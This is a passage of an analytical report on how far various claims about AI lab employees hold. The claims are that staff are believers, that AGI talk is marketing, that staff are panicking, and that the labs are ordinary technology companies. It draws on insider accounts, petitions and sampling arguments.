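Some staff have resigned or demanded an immediate halt, but if most were panicking, many more would probably have done so. Signers of the July petition asked only for the ability to slow down later, and the colleagues who publicly supported Coxon kept their jobs. According to Gilman, one of those colleagues, Samuel Marks, wrote that alarm is greatest among those who work most closely with AI, and that they continue because of competition. People can be very worried for years and still keep working. Marks's claim about who is most alarmed may not hold for everyone, since one of the most frightened signers was a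 manager in operations.

The November reports of employees who feared their companies' unreleased models are the best evidence of widespread alarm, but they don't show how many employees felt that way. Fear may also be more common than it looks. Sun told Qureshi that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, which gives ambitious young researchers a reason to keep their fears to themselves.

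### Ordinary technology companies

The most detailed insider account of OpenAI as a workplace is Calvin French-Owen's blog post *Reflections on OpenAI* (July 2025). French-Owen, who co-founded the software company Segment, worked at OpenAI from May 2024 until about three weeks before he published the post. He is the engineer who cut short his paternity leave for the Codex sprint.

Much of what he describes would be familiar at any fast-growing technology company. Engineers ran everything on Slack and duplicated one another's code, and the company's tests kept failing. Many of his fellow engineers had come from Meta, and he thought OpenAI resembled Meta in its early years, with a popular app, immature infrastructure and a desire to move quickly. The company measured success in subscriptions, even for Codex, a tool for programmers.

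French-Owen says the lab was more serious than outsiders might expect, partly because there is a lot to get right in building AGI. He also mentions the hundreds of millions of people who relied on ChatGPT, some for medical advice or therapy, and the competition with Google, Meta and Anthropic. He doesn't describe people talking about AGI all day. He saw more safety work on practical dangers, such as hate speech and biological weapons, than on an intelligence explosion or AI that seeks power, though some people did work on those.

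He also said that he could describe only part of the company. Some teams sprinted all the time, others monitored long training runs, and others worked at a steadier pace. Research, product and sales teams planned over very different periods. He wrote that "there's no single OpenAI experience", and that people's goals and opinions varied with their team and how long they had been there.

Readers drew opposite conclusions from the post. One thought it showed that OpenAI, whatever it said in public, treated AI as regular technology and was trying to build products that would sell. Others pointed to his remark that it is hard to imagine building anything as impactful as AGI, and wondered whether employees had come to believe their own marketing. Another reader asked whether everyone at OpenAI shared the leaders' vision and what happened to those who didn't, questions the post doesn't answer.

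The comparison with Meta fits how people at OpenAI work better than what they think they are making. Few ordinary technology companies have hundreds of employees who sign a petition for the means to slow their own industry down, and few ask their economists to model what a "singularity" would do to national output and unemployment, as Amodei did, according to 凤凰网. Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 458* that society cannot treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as far as he expects. His argument is about the technology, so it doesn't conflict with French-Owen's account of slow tests and Slack messages.

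### A remark about monkeys

A single memorable remark can come to represent a whole industry. Sun told Qureshi about a man at a conference workshop who was tired of hearing people worry about what would happen to humans after AGI. He worried more that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge, and he thought superintelligent AI systems deserved a place in the future more than people did. Another influential person told Sun on a walk that he cared more about what AI systems would do with one another in a thousand years than about what happened to humans next year.

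A reporter could easily mislead readers by building an article about the labs around these two men, because Sun did not identify either as a lab employee and doubted that their view was common inside the labs. She raised it because influential people hold it and she thinks it makes agreement on safety policy harder, which can be true even if very few people share it.

Sun's remedy is to talk to people from every camp, including academics, policy experts and both political parties, and to trust claims that many of them agree on. This works well for questions such as whether AI makes cyberattacks easier. It is less useful for finding out what lab employees believe, because outside experts know no more about that than other outsiders do.

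### Why the accounts differ

Frightened or angry employees have more reason to contact a journalist than those who like their jobs. People who leave because of their fears are also more likely to write about it than people who leave for ordinary reasons. For example, David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and then argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear power plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

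French-Owen's account may instead be too favorable to OpenAI. He wrote that he might return to the company, and he thanked dozens of colleagues by name. Some readers assumed that he still held shares and did not want to offend anyone. The post doesn't confirm that he held shares, but a former employee who is a shareholder or may want to return has reason to leave out the worst parts. It is also not obvious how shares would affect someone's public statements about AGI, since bold predictions may raise a company's value, but warnings of extinction may bring regulation that lowers it.

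The accounts also describe different periods. The Post's careers page is from 2022, Hao's book mostly covers OpenAI before it expanded greatly, and French-Owen left before the security incidents of 2026. He observed that the longer people had been at OpenAI, the more they tended to see it as a research lab or a nonprofit working for the good of humanity. Long-serving employees know the best stories and have had more time to meet reporters, so an account that relies on them will probably overstate how devoted the typical employee is to the company's mission.

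Differences between teams can have a similar effect. The Codex team had about 17 people, including two in sales and marketing, when OpenAI employed around 3,000. An account of OpenAI based on those seven weeks with the team would have described the working lives of about 0.6 percent of the staff.

Even a reporter who chose people at random would need to interview a lot of them. Gao has surveyed people at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, on whether they know what "AGI" stands for, and the experience made him distrust anecdotes. He explains that a survey would need about 400 people in each of two years to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of 10 percentage points in the share who know.

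The same calculation applies to comparisons between labs. If a researcher surveyed 90 randomly chosen employees at each of two companies, roughly the number of OpenAI people Hao interviewed, they could reliably detect a difference in the share who expected AGI soon only if it was at least about 20 percentage points. With 13 from each, the difference would have to be about 50 points. Readers can't use Hao's or the Post's interviews to work out at which lab this belief is more common. Neither was trying to measure that, and interviews are a good way to learn how a company works.

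### What employees may say

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements barred employees from criticising the company after they left, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested shares. OpenAI abandoned the practice after Vox reported it. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter warning of the dangers of advanced AI (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers*). All four signers who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

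By contrast, about five in six of the OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day in July 2026 gave their names. Staff had probably become more willing to speak, but the comparison exaggerates the change, because OpenAI was a target of the first letter and a supporter of the second.

According to Curi, employees now have a lot of freedom on social media, where top researchers can even insult rivals. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives have to take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep such people.

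Companies control interviews more tightly. In an online discussion, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind said that large companies generally let employees talk to journalists or appear on podcasts only if they trust them not to say anything that could produce a hostile headline. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast, and podcasters agree because they want to interview other employees later. The researcher said only true things in interviews but avoided some subjects, and admitted that listeners who expected complete frankness might draw the wrong conclusions. An employee who made an awkward remark would probably lose permission to give interviews. Dismissal was more likely for someone who kept giving them after being told to stop.

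The same researcher doubted that even 50 lab employees would publicly ask for every lab, including their own, to be shut down. More than 1,100 people later signed the July petition in one day, but they were asking for much less. The two figures are compatible because the number of people willing to speak publicly depends heavily on what they would have to say.

Some of the pressure comes from employees themselves. Another participant in the discussion, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, remembered being vaguely afraid to speak in public, often without anything specific to fear. The fear was stronger at OpenAI. For a time, this person didn't much care whether they stayed there but was still scared of doing something that might get them fired.

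OpenAI dismissed three safety employees on 1 October 2026, and Curi took it as a signal that the company would tolerate only so much dissent. The company's stated reason was mishandling of sensitive information, not the employees' opinions, but colleagues who can't tell exactly where the line is may share less of both.

Even if OpenAI applies that distinction fairly, it limits what outsiders can learn. An employee may say publicly that AI could kill everyone, but may not publish their team's forecasts, an internal poll or the results of an unreleased model. The public therefore hears many strong opinions from lab staff but learns very little about how many of their colleagues agree.

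### How far each claim holds

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | How far it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labs are communities of believers | The Post's account of shared beliefs and culture interviews at Anthropic; Hao's interviews with OpenAI staff | Amodei's reported concern about new hires; differences by team and length of service at OpenAI, which French-Owen describes; Gao's public warning about a bubble | Fairly well for Anthropic's early staff, less well for OpenAI after 2023. These accounts barely test it at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. |
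| Talk of AGI is marketing that staff do not believe | The commercial value of safety, which Fortune describes; one OpenAI employee's guess about colleagues | Amodei's 2022 memo; Coxon's lost equity; Anthropic's August survey | The talk does help the companies. The claim that staff don't believe it is probably false at Anthropic and uncertain elsewhere. |
| The staff are in a state of panic | Coxon's resignation; reports of fear about unreleased models | The "full panic" in Axios was about public opinion; the July petition asked only for a way to slow down later | Serious alarm is real, but nobody knows how common it is. Panic describes few of the employees who have spoken publicly. |
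| The labs are ordinary technology companies with unusual publicity | French-Owen on OpenAI's likeness to early Meta; the OpenAI employee who said most colleagues see work as just a job | The July petition; Anthropic's economic models of a singularity | Well for much of the daily work, but poorly for what leaders and many researchers think they are building. |
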